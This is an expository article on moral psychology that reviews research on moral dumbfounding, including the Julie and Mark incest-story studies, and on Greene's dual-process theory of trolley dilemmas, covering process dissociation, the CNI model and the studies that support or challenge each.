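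Other evidence suggests that people invent explanations for what they do. Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave participants electric shocks after telling some of them that a pill they had taken (in fact a placebo) would produce the same symptoms as a shock. These participants tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The rest gave other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. Haidt thinks people justify moral verdicts similarly, by picking a plausible reason from those their culture supplies. A young child may say that hitting is wrong because "she'll get punished", but the child's verdict cannot depend on punishment, because children of that age also say that hitting would be wrong if nobody punished it.

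Haidt's remaining reason is that moral behaviour seems to depend more on emotion than on reasoning. People who score well on tests of moral reasoning behave only slightly better than others once researchers control for intelligence. Daniel Batson and colleagues had participants watch a woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. Those who felt empathy for her generally offered to take her place, even when they were free to leave. Haidt also cites evidence from psychopathy and brain damage.

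These findings are good evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own verdicts, but weaker evidence that the verdicts had no reasons behind them. The child who cites punishment may be responding to the pain that hitting causes without being able to say so. The death penalty experiment shows what people do with a verdict they already hold, not how they reached it. Only the evidence about behaviour singles out emotion, and it concerns action rather than judgment. Someone could judge without emotion that a stranger deserves help and still need empathy to act on that judgment. Haidt needs a case in which people keep a verdict after losing every reason for it.

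### Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy set out to produce such cases. Psychologists usually call the study unpublished because it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, though Lund University's psychology department issued it as a 29-page report. In its best-known story, siblings Julie and Mark are travelling in France and decide to have sex. She is on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology lab eats part of a corpse.

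About thirty students at the University of Virginia took part. An interviewer asked each whether the siblings' act was OK and then played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that no harm had occurred and that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. At the start 20% said the act was OK, and by the end 32% did.

The experimenters defined moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". They looked for students who dropped one argument after another, seemed confused, said that incest is "just wrong", or admitted that they could not explain their verdict. Haidt argues that people feel a flash of revulsion at the story and condemn the act because of it. On his account, refuting their arguments does not change their verdict because it was never based on those arguments.

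The 68% figure, often taken as the measure of dumbfounding, counts everyone who still condemned the act at the end, whether or not the interviewer had addressed their actual reason.

### Did they have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would go unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

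Haidt could reply that the interviewer's job was to remove such doubts. So Royzman and colleagues interviewed another 28 students and told them outright that no harm had occurred or would occur. Of the 21 who condemned the act, 19 heard this counterargument, and none of them changed their verdict. Most withdrew reasons they had given earlier, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but "just feel it's wrong", which looks like dumbfounding. But when the experimenters asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences. When confronted with the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

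The students had also given up reasons that the counterargument did not refute. Some had said that the act *could* have caused harm, which can be true even though it turned out well. People condemn a drunk driver for the risk she took even if she gets home safely, and they can condemn Julie and Mark for the same reason. An online experiment using a version of the story about first cousins gives this some support. People who had just read three ways the act could have caused harm rated its wrongness 5.04 on a seven-point scale, against 4.57 among people who had read three irrelevant ways the trip could have gone differently. The difference is small, but it shows that thinking about risk can make people judge the act more harshly.

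Other students had said that incest is wrong in itself. If an interviewer accepts only harm as a reason, people who think this way will seem to have no reason for their view. Conservatives appeal to considerations other than harm more often than liberals do, which may help explain why Haidt and Matthew Hersh had earlier found them more likely to become dumbfounded when explaining their views on sexual morality.

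In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the cases that these reasons do not explain. They surveyed 53 students over a semester, and treated a student as lacking reasons only if the student believed that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the act. When interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, one withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his verdict but could not reconcile it with his other answers.

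The ten students who met both conditions and did not condemn the act are at least as informative. About 32 of the other 39 condemned it. So most students who had no reason to condemn the act did not, as a rationalist would expect.

This evidence is not decisive, because the students gave their verdicts four weeks before they answered the questions about harm. They may have condemned the act first and then doubted that it could be harmless. Haidt suggests that, similarly, a gut feeling against abortion may cause people to believe that life begins at conception. Royzman and colleagues accept that people sometimes infer harm from wrongness, but point out that people who sincerely hold such a belief still have a reason. That is a good answer to the claim that people have no reasons, but it does not refute Haidt's causal claim, since revulsion could produce both the condemnation and the belief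 in harm.

### How the definition sets the rate

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that a person's agreement with a reason does not show that they based their judgment on it. They imagine two friends, one of whom doesn't want to swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. The other remarks that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and the first says "exactly", even though the crowd was not why he declined. Similarly, a student who agrees that incest might do harm may have condemned it for some other reason or for none.

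To allow for this, they asked 110 people to explain their verdicts in their own words. Before reading the story, participants said whether breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. The questions about whether participants believed the siblings' act was harmless came at the end. After presenting counterarguments, they asked participants to choose between saying that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, and that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. They counted only people who chose the last answer as dumbfounded. They then compared Royzman and colleagues' method of deciding who had a reason, which relies on what people endorse, with their own, which also requires people to have mentioned the reason when explaining their verdict.

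| Who counts as dumbfounded | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who still condemns the act after counterarguments | Björklund and colleagues | 68% of about 30 |
| Anyone who condemns it and says they have no strong reason | Royzman and colleagues, interviews | 15 of the 21 who condemned it |
| Anyone who condemns it, believes it harmless, thinks only harm makes norm-breaking wrong, and cannot resolve the conflict | Royzman and colleagues, semester study | 1 of 53 |
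| Anyone who says it is wrong but cannot think of a reason | McHugh and colleagues | 20 of 110 |
| The same, excluding everyone who endorsed a principle about harm or norms | McHugh and colleagues | 0 of 14 |
| The same, excluding only people who endorsed such a principle and had also mentioned it | McHugh and colleagues | 8 of 52 |

The last three results come from the same 110 people, so the differences between them are entirely due to the definition. McHugh and colleagues have a good argument against relying on endorsement alone. Of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with the act, 12 had endorsed a principle that supposedly gave them a reason to condemn it, so those principles evidently did not determine their verdicts. But requiring people to mention a reason can miss reasons they had. Someone may condemn the siblings because of the risk to their relationship and not write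 this down, and if reasoning can be unconscious, failing to state a reason is poor evidence of not having one.

McHugh and colleagues also argue that pressure to appear consistent can remove dumbfounding, just as pressure to cooperate can create it. Before the final interviews, four of Royzman's 53 students qualified as dumbfounded, which is significantly more than none. Three of them stopped qualifying only after an interviewer pointed out their inconsistencies and invited them to revise their answers.

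McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, reports that experimenters can reliably get dumbfounded responses, in which people say that an act is wrong but that they cannot say why, both in interviews and on a computer. He and colleagues reported in 2023 that these responses also occur in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. In the strictest of these counts, only a small minority of people are dumbfounded, and most people who condemn Julie and Mark can offer a reason they believe.

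These stories are also unusual. Haidt acknowledges that taboo violations suit his model especially well and asks whether it can cover the whole range of moral judgment. People who condemn the carer can probably give reasons, such as that the money was the patient's and that he trusted her.

### Intuitions that learn

A more basic objection is that people can respond to good reasons they cannot state. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. If moral intuitions are like this, someone who is dumbfounded about the siblings might still have condemned them for a good reason.

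Haidt agrees that people learn their intuitions, at least in part. He thinks that evolution prepares children to develop a wide range of them, and that growing up in a particular culture strengthens some and weakens others, much as infants lose the ability to hear differences between speech sounds that their language doesn't use. In his view, this learning depends more on practice than on instruction. Children in Orissa, in India, grow up in houses and temples where some rooms are purer than others, and by moving through them they acquire a feeling for purity that a visitor can only learn about as a set of facts. Haidt also cites a study by Yasuko Minoura of Japanese children who lived in California for a few years. Those who were there between the ages of nine and fifteen came to feel about friendships as Americans do. Those who arrived later could state the American norms but never came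 to find them self-evident.

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom argued in 2003 that people also shape their intuitions by thinking. How people feel about an event depends on how they interpret it, and they can deliberately reinterpret it. If Ann learns that the patient had asked the carer to take the money and buy his groceries, her anger disappears at once. People also choose what to expose themselves to, which influences the intuitions they will have later. Cordelia Fine made a related argument in 2006 from research on prejudice. People committed to treating others fairly can, with effort, change their automatic reactions, so a quick judgment may result from deliberate effort years earlier. An experimenter who looks only for reasoning at the moment of judgment would miss that earlier effort.

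Peter Railton went further in 2014 and argued that the affective system is itself a means of learning. On his view, feelings embody expectations about what is likely to happen and how good or bad it would be, and experience continually adjusts them. Someone who has lived among other people for decades has learned far more about trust, resentment and family life than she could put into words, and she draws on this when something strikes her as wrong. Railton calls such intuitions attuned. To show how attunement might explain the response to Julie and Mark, he imagines siblings who play Russian roulette, come to no harm, and feel closer afterwards. People would still think the siblings should not have done it, and that judgment would not seem irrational. People's unease about incest may likewise reflect a sense of what it puts at risk.

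Railton's proposal treats feeling as a cause of moral judgment, as sentimentalists want, and as sensitive to evidence, as rationalists want. But attunement depends on what a person has had the chance to learn from. Someone raised among people who despised beggars would find that contempt for beggars met with approval, and her intuitions would adapt to that too. Michael Lacewing, who writes about moral intuition as a form of expertise, therefore asks whether what moral experts get right is entirely relative to their culture or reflects something more universal. One can at least check whether an intuition changes with the facts that matter. Ann's verdict passes this test if it changes when she learns about the groceries and stays the same when she learns that the patient is a foreigner.

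Haidt replied to Pizarro and Bloom that the processes they describe do occur but are rare in everyday life, and that his model already allows for them as private reflection. He had also written in 2001 that quick, effortless mental processes are generally quite accurate. As an example of how to improve moral judgment, he cited the schools Kohlberg set up in the 1970s, where students made and enforced their own rules. He suggested that years of doing this might refine their intuitions about fairness. Haidt and Railton therefore agree that moral intuitions can improve with experience, but Haidt attributes the improvement mainly to peers and custom, while Railton attributes it mainly to what people learn about the consequences of acts.

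It is hard to say whether Haidt is right that private reasoning is rare. His evidence comes mainly from general research on how people argue and explain themselves. And if Fine is right, counting how often people reason when they judge would understate the influence of reasoning, because it would leave out the earlier reasoning that formed their intuitions.

### What follows about feeling

Haidt includes affect in his definition of moral intuition, but a bare sense that something is bad is enough to satisfy it. Any judgment that an act was wrong includes such a sense, even the tired panel member's. Sentimentalists who hold that feelings cause moral judgments need the stronger claim that a feeling helps produce the verdict.

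Most of the evidence for the model does not bear on the stronger claim that moral intuitions are emotional. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe people's inability to justify strong convictions as a central reason to think that moral judgment is rapid, automatic and unconscious, but a process can have all three properties without being emotional.

Haidt does have some evidence linking feeling to moral judgment. With Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he asked people in Brazil and the United States about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Whether people said they would be bothered by watching the act predicted their verdicts better than whether they thought it had harmed anyone. But people may be bothered by an act because they think it is wrong. In the semester study by Royzman and colleagues, students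 who reported more disgust at the siblings were more likely to condemn them, but disgust no longer predicted the verdict once the experimenters controlled for whether students believed the relationship would survive. The study had only 53 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of disgust.

Batson and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect. They gave people false readings of their bodily reactions to stories in which either freedom or equality was under threat. When people were later asked to choose one of these values as the theme for a week of university events, they tended to choose the one they had supposedly reacted to more strongly. Since the readings were false, this may show that people treat their apparent feelings as evidence of what they value, which is different from a feeling directly producing a verdict. Haidt's most direct evidence comes from an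 experiment with hypnotically induced disgust.

Haidt also proposed giving people a distracting task while they make moral judgments. If the judgments come from intuition, distraction should impair people's justifications but not their judgments. He and Björklund reported in 2008 that distraction increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgments. McHugh later ran seven experiments, four of them with distracting tasks, and found only weak support for the explanations of dumbfounding he tested, including that it arises from a conflict between intuition and deliberation.

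Even a clear success would not have shown that the intuition was a feeling. Distraction interferes with effortful thought, so an unconscious inference about ownership and trust might survive it as easily as a flash of anger. To find out which one produces the verdict on the carer, experimenters would have to change what people feel without changing the facts of the case.

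## Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene approached this problem with two cases that philosophers had debated for decades. In both, one person dies if you act and five die if you don't, but people judge the two acts very differently.

In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them only by hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* dilemma, a trolley again threatens five people, and you are standing next to a large stranger on a bridge over the track. You can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

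Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, considers the Kantian suggestion that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track merely happens to be in the way. In a variant of the switch case, the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Hitting the switch now uses that person too, yet most people still approve of it. Greene allows that some principle might separate the cases, but he is puzzled that nearly everyone separates them easily when philosophers have struggled to find a principle that fits people's verdicts. He proposes that people judge the two acts differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch.

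The difference in verdicts is well established. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) found it among both English and Chinese participants, and cites a study in which people in all 42 countries surveyed ranked such dilemmas in the same order. Greene's explanation of the difference is much more controversial.

### Two processes in competition

Psychologists call approval of the harmful act in these cases a *utilitarian* response, because utilitarians judge acts by their consequences. They call disapproval a *deontological* response, because deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. These labels describe only the answer, not how the person reached it.

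Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, attributes deontological responses to automatic emotional reactions and utilitarian responses to controlled thinking. In the footbridge dilemma, the two processes work roughly like this:

1. Imagining the push sets off an immediate negative feeling, which favours the answer that pushing is wrong.
2. A slower and more effortful process compares five deaths with one, which favours the answer that pushing is right.
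3. The two processes conflict. The feeling usually wins, and someone who approves of pushing has to overcome it.

In the switch dilemma, imagining the act produces a weaker feeling or none, so the comparison of outcomes usually decides the matter.

Greene is therefore a sentimentalist about the causes of some verdicts and closer to a rationalist about the causes of others. Haidt thought that people seldom reason their way to a verdict against their own intuition, but on Greene's theory ordinary people do this whenever they approve of pushing the stranger off the footbridge.

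The theory explains less about the carer who steals from her patient. In 2001 Greene classed a dilemma as "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and the injury did not come from redirecting an existing threat. He classed all other moral dilemmas as "impersonal", including one about keeping the money in a lost wallet. The carer's theft would also be impersonal, so the theory gives little reason to expect a strong emotional reaction, but people do get angry at her. Greene offered the distinction only as a first attempt, and he later pointed out that the dual-process theory could be right even if the distinction is wrong. Without a replacement, though, the theory does not predict which acts will cause a strong emotional reaction.

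### Brain scans and reaction times

For the 2001 study, Greene and his colleagues scanned two groups of nine people while they judged 60 dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge dilemma and a case of taking one person's organs to give to five others. While people considered the personal dilemmas, three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active than during the other dilemmas. Areas linked to working memory were less active, though one of these differences did not appear in the second group.

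The philosopher Colin Klein objected in 2011 that researchers cannot infer emotion from activity in these brain areas, because the areas also do other things. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, add that the supposedly emotional areas belong to what neuroscientists call the default mode network. A more recent study linked activity in this network to how much detail people were holding in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience. The footbridge case may therefore produce more activity in these areas because people picture it more vividly than the switch case.

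The 2001 scans also compared different dilemmas, so they could not show what distinguishes people who approve of pushing from people who disapprove. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004) compared different answers to the same kind of dilemma. In one case, participants considered whether to kill a crying baby to save many townspeople. Consistent with the theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, which many neuroscientists think detects conflict between responses, was more active during difficult personal dilemmas than during easy ones. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in deliberate control, was more active when people gave utilitarian answers, which also fits the theory.

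But an area the researchers had associated with emotion was also more active when people gave utilitarian answers. They accepted that this ruled out simply pairing utilitarian judgment with thinking and deontological judgment with feeling. The theory would also lead us to expect more activity in emotional areas when people gave deontological answers, but Quinlan and Cohen note that the study did not report this.

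The reaction times seemed at first to be better evidence. In the Stroop task, people are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, because they read the word automatically. Greene predicted a similar delay when people approve of pushing the stranger, because they would have to answer against their feeling. In the 2001 data, people took longer to approve of personal harms than to disapprove of them, but there was no such difference for impersonal dilemmas.

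Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2009 and found that a few dilemmas had produced the whole effect. The harm in those dilemmas had no good justification, so almost everybody quickly rejected it. Without these dilemmas, people were no slower to approve than to disapprove. Greene agreed that the original result was an artifact and gave the theory no support. He argued that stronger evidence had since appeared, including studies of patients with frontal lobe damage and an experiment he had run partly because of this flaw.

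### Giving people something else to do

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2007) tested the theory by intervening in the judgment process, which brain scans do not do. In *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 82 people answered moral dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen. In one condition, they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. All the dilemmas were "high-conflict" cases, in which the harm has a clear justification and people disagree about whether it is right. Watching for 5s should interfere with utilitarian answers if they need effortful thinking, but should not affect deontological answers if they come from an automatic feeling.

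The extra task slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second but did not slow deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian answers less common, although the researchers had expected it to, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains. They reasoned that if the task impaired the process that opposes the feeling against pushing, but left that feeling just as strong, some people who would otherwise have approved of pushing would disapprove.

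Greene could answer that the load only delayed the comparison of outcomes. People had no time limit, so they could still finish comparing outcomes and overcome the feeling. This reading is reasonable, and it implies that a deadline should change people's answers. But it also means that the experiment supports the theory only through reaction times, a kind of evidence that had already misled the researchers once.

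Greene's follow-up analysis raises another difficulty. When participants had no extra task, those who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while those who rarely gave utilitarian answers gave them more slowly. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up the answers of the more utilitarian people.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for reaction times in moral dilemmas in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012). They propose that each person is drawn to both answers, that people differ in how utilitarian they are, and that dilemmas differ in how hard it is to give a utilitarian answer. People take longest when the two answers appeal to them about equally. They are also slow to give an answer that is unusual for them, whichever answer it is. On this account, people are slow to approve of pushing because few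 find it attractive, so we need not suppose that they first have a deontological response and then override it. The account also predicts what Greene found in his more utilitarian participants. It does not by itself explain why cognitive load slowed only utilitarian answers, which Greene's theory explains better.

### Two tendencies behind one answer

Someone might approve of pushing the stranger because she wants to save as many people as possible, or because she does not much mind killing him. A researcher who only counts approvals cannot tell these reasons apart, so in 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a method called *process dissociation* to separate them.

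The method adds dilemmas in which the harm does *not* have the better outcome. Pushing the stranger to save five people from a bruise would be an example. Someone who cares about outcomes will reject this harm, and so will someone who objects to harming people. The method then uses two rates:

- R₁ is how often a person rejects harm when rejecting it also has the best outcome.
- R₂ is how often she rejects harm when the harm has the better outcome.

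It estimates a utilitarian tendency U and a deontological tendency D as follows:

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

The formulas for U and D assume that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. Otherwise, she rejects harm on principle with probability D and accepts it with probability 1 − D. When rejecting harm has the better outcome, she may reject it because of the outcome or on principle, so her probability of rejecting it is R₁ = U + (1 − U)D. When harm has the better outcome, she rejects it only on principle, so the probability is R₂ = (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and dividing R₂ by 1 − U gives D.

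For a person who rejects harm 80% of the time in the first kind of dilemma and 50% of the time in the second, U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and D = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. If she rejected harm 50% of the time in both, she would accept beneficial harm just as often, but U would be 0 because her answers would not depend on the outcomes.

Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, gave such dilemmas to 208 people in China, who accepted the harm 62% of the time when it led to the better outcome. Their average U was only 0.19, so they also accepted the harm about 43% of the time when it did more harm than good. Much of their acceptance evidently had nothing to do with saving more people, so the 62% figure overstates their preference for utilitarian answers.

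Process dissociation also allows a more direct test of Greene's theory, which predicts that cognitive load will reduce U in particular. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, a paper from 2025, describes an experiment in which memorising a string of digits reduced U, but it presents the wider evidence on load as still under debate.

### The CNI model

Process dissociation leaves another ambiguity unresolved. In both trolley dilemmas, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing, so people who refuse to push may simply prefer not to get involved.

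Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, illustrate this with a changed footbridge dilemma. The man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and his body would stop it, but you could save him by grabbing his arm. The norm of saving a person in danger now calls for action, while the better outcome requires you to do nothing. Someone who would neither push the man in the original dilemma nor grab his arm in this one is avoiding action more than following the norm against harm.

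The *CNI model* separates these influences by estimating three quantities for each person or group. C is sensitivity to consequences, N is sensitivity to moral norms, and I is a general preference for inaction. The model needs answers to four versions of each dilemma. In one set, you direct a hospital where a student has a contagious virus. The only drug that can stop the virus from spreading would kill her, though the virus itself will not, so a norm forbids you to give her the drug. In one version the virus kills old people and children, so giving her the drug would do more good than harm, and in another it causes only stomach cramps. In the other two versions, the student will die of the virus unless you send her home for treatment, so a norm requires you to act. Moving her risks spreading the virus, which is again either deadly or mild for other people.

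The model is a probability tree with three branching points. The person decides by consequences with probability C. If she does not, she follows the norm with probability N. If she uses neither consequences nor the norm, she does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The table shows what she does at the end of each branch.

| What decides the answer | Probability | Norm forbids acting, acting does more good | Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm | Norm requires acting, acting does more good | Norm requires acting, acting does more harm |
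|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | C | Act | Do nothing | Act | Do nothing |
| Norm | (1 − C)N | Do nothing | Do nothing | Act | Act |
| Preference for inaction | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Preference for action | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | Act | Act | Act | Act |

The probability of acting in each version is the sum of the rows marked "Act" in its column. Suppose C = 0.30, N = 0.40 and I = 0.60. The four branches then have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.252 and 0.168. The person acts 47% of the time in the first version (0.30 + 0.168), 17% in the second, 75% in the third and 45% in the fourth. Researchers work backwards from the four observed rates to find the values of C, N and I that come closest to reproducing them.

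The CNI model estimates three unknowns from four rates, so it can fail to fit the data. Process dissociation estimates two unknowns from two rates, so it will nearly always produce an answer whether or not its assumptions are true. Gawronski and Ng report that the CNI model has fitted the data adequately in all but a few studies. When people took the test again a month later, their scores for C and N were very similar (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but their scores for I were much less stable (0.41). Zou and colleagues left out 40 of their 208 participants because the model fitted their answers poorly. They also object that nobody has shown that people fall back on a preference for inaction only when they have considered neither consequences nor norms, as the order of the tree implies.

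The CNI model helps researchers interpret groups who give many utilitarian answers, such as people high in psychopathic traits, but it does not measure feeling. A high N could come from dread at the thought of killing the student or from calmly applying a rule, as the tired panel member does when she condemns the carer.

### Learning that an act is bad

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that the two processes differ in what they evaluate. One evaluates types of act, using values learned from past rewards and punishments. The other predicts what an act will lead to in the present case and evaluates those outcomes. Researchers who study learning call the first *model-free* and the second *model-based*, because only the second uses a model of how the world works.

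The stored value changes a little each time the act leads to something good or bad. If Q is the stored value, r is the reward or punishment, and *a* is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

new Q = Q + a(r − Q)

Suppose a child starts with no view about pushing people (Q = 0) and is punished each time she pushes someone. Each punishment counts as −1, and *a* is 0.2. After the first punishment, Q is −0.2. The second moves it a fifth of the remaining distance towards −1, to −0.36, and after ten it is about −0.89. By then pushing itself has a strongly negative value, so the child is put off by it without having to think about its consequences.

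On the footbridge, the forecasting process predicts one death if you push and five if you don't, so it favours pushing. The stored value of −0.89 counts against pushing whatever the push achieves. Hearing that five people will live does not change this value, because only being rewarded for pushing could do that. With the same learning rate, it would take three rewards of +1 to bring the value above zero. Few people have got into trouble for hitting a switch, so little opposes the forecast in the switch dilemma.

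This version of the theory can better explain why people condemn the carer. Parents and teachers punish children for taking other people's things, so taking acquires a negative value, which still applies when the patient will never notice the loss. Hume had to suppose that people who condemn her imagine the misery such thefts usually cause, but the learning version does not need that assumption.

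But the hearer's verdict changes immediately if she learns that the patient had asked the carer to take the money and buy his groceries, whereas a stored value for taking money should change only slowly. Cushman and Crockett could answer that the hearer now sees the act as running an errand, which has a different stored value. Then some process must classify the act, taking account of ownership, consent and intention, before any stored value can apply. Rationalists who think the mind has a moral grammar will say that the moral judgment happens in this process.

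Jiang and Harvey's study included a comparison that bears on both versions. In half of their dilemmas, anyone the trolley hit would die. In the others, anyone it hit would be badly hurt but with no life-changing consequences. People were no more willing to push in the milder dilemmas, although one might expect them to be if they refuse because the thought of pushing upsets them. A value attached to pushing itself would explain this result, because it does not depend on what happens afterwards. However, the five people also stood to lose less in the milder dilemmas, so pushing did less good as well as less harm, and the two changes may have cancelled out.

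The learning version also changes the dispute between sentimentalists and rationalists. Greene opposed feeling to thinking, but in the learning version both processes need values, since predicting five deaths would not lead someone indifferent to death to prefer one action over another. Hume made the same point about ultimate ends. It is less clear whether the stored value counts as a feeling. People might feel a pang of dread at the thought of pushing, or the value might steer them away from pushing without their feeling anything.

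### Whether utilitarian answers come second

If people reach utilitarian answers by overriding a quick feeling, they should give fewer of those answers when rushed. In two small experiments, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found that people who had to answer quickly did give fewer utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case.

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested this on a much larger sample of over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the main experiment, 1,102 of them answered four dilemmas. Half had to answer each within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Across all four dilemmas, 48.6% of the hurried group's answers were utilitarian, compared with 45.3% for those who waited, which is not a significant difference. In the footbridge dilemma, 25% of the hurried group approved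 of pushing, compared with 15% of those who waited. Greene's theory predicts the opposite, and he devised it to explain this dilemma. A dilemma about throwing an injured person off an overcrowded lifeboat showed a small difference in the direction his theory predicts.

In a separate experiment with 311 people, mental load had no overall effect either. Participants under load gave utilitarian answers 46.0% of the time, compared with 50.7% for those not under load.

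A defender of Greene could reasonably question whether these participants were under enough pressure. Thirty-five seconds is long enough to read a short dilemma and think about it. The researchers checked that time pressure made people more intuitive, but with a different task and a seven-second limit. In the load experiment, nearly a third of the load group did a tiring task before the dilemmas and had nothing extra to do while answering them. So the study is good evidence against a large effect of hurrying people, and weaker evidence about load. The footbridge result is harder to explain away, because insufficient pressure should have produced no difference.

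Bence Bago and Wim De Neys looked at the order of the two answers directly. They asked people to give the first answer that came to mind and then to think it over and answer again. Quinlan and Cohen report how the pairs of answers turned out:

| First answer | Final answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | about 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | about 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | about 10% |

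The remaining 5% or so presumably switched from utilitarian to deontological. Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5% had been utilitarian from the start. People therefore do not usually need to correct a deontological intuition to give a utilitarian answer.

The same figures give some support to Greene's theory. About half of the people whose first answer was deontological changed it, compared with about one in sixteen of those whose first answer was utilitarian. When people changed their minds after thinking, they usually moved towards the utilitarian answer, as Greene predicts. But this could also happen if people answer somewhat at random and favour utilitarian answers overall, because anyone who happened to start with the less common deontological answer would then be likely to switch.

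In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Michał Białek and De Neys report that people who gave deontological answers were sensitive to utilitarian considerations, even under cognitive load. They favour a hybrid theory in which people have both deontological and utilitarian intuitions. Burcu Gürçay and Baron similarly hold that both answers are available from the beginning and that people weigh them against each other. If so, Greene may be right that the two answers conflict but wrong that the utilitarian one requires slow thinking. A quick response to numbers, such as a sense that five deaths are worse than one, could then be as intuitive as a horror of pushing someone to their death.

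### Mice instead of people

Participants in these experiments all judged imaginary cases, but Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) arranged a real one. Participants faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant, who made the choice alone, pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another group read about the same situation and said what they would do.

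Thirty-four percent of the people who only imagined the dilemma chose to let the five mice get the shock, compared with 16% of those who faced the real cages. People's answers to questionnaires about hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice.

The result does not contradict Greene, even though one might have expected real animals to arouse more feeling and so make people less willing to act. Pressing a button resembles hitting the switch, where Greene expects little emotional resistance. The result is a greater problem for anyone who treats people's answers to trolley dilemmas as a measure of how they would behave. The stakes were also much lower than in those dilemmas, and people may feel quite differently about shocking a mouse than about killing a stranger.

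### Three assumptions

Quinlan and Cohen argue that most of the evidence for Greene's theory takes the theory for granted. When researchers count approval of pushing as a sign of utilitarian reasoning and disapproval as a sign of deontological reasoning, they rely on three assumptions:

1. *Exclusivity.* People faced with a moral dilemma use only these two kinds of reasoning. They never answer at random, for instance, or ask what a good person would do.
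2. *Prescription.* Each kind of reasoning always recommends the same answer. Reasoning about consequences always favours saving the larger group, and deontological reasoning always forbids the killing.
3. *Infallibility.* Neither kind of reasoning ever goes wrong. Someone who tries to work out the best outcome never ends up choosing the other option by mistake.

Suppose half the participants approve of pushing and half disapprove. On the usual interpretation, those who approved reasoned about consequences and those who disapproved followed a rule. If exclusivity is false, they might all have been guessing. If infallibility is false, they might all have been trying to bring about the best outcome, and half of them got it wrong. And if deontological reasoning can favour action, as when someone thinks she has a duty to rescue people, some of those who approved may have been following a rule.

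According to Quinlan and Cohen, process dissociation and the CNI model have the same problem, because they also assume that a process always produces its own answer once it is engaged. In the earlier example, the estimate U = 0.30 assumes that the person decided by outcomes 30% of the time and made no mistakes. But she would have rejected harm at the same two rates, 80% and 50%, if she had decided by outcomes 40% of the time, chosen the wrong option in one of every eight of those decisions, and had a D of 0.75.

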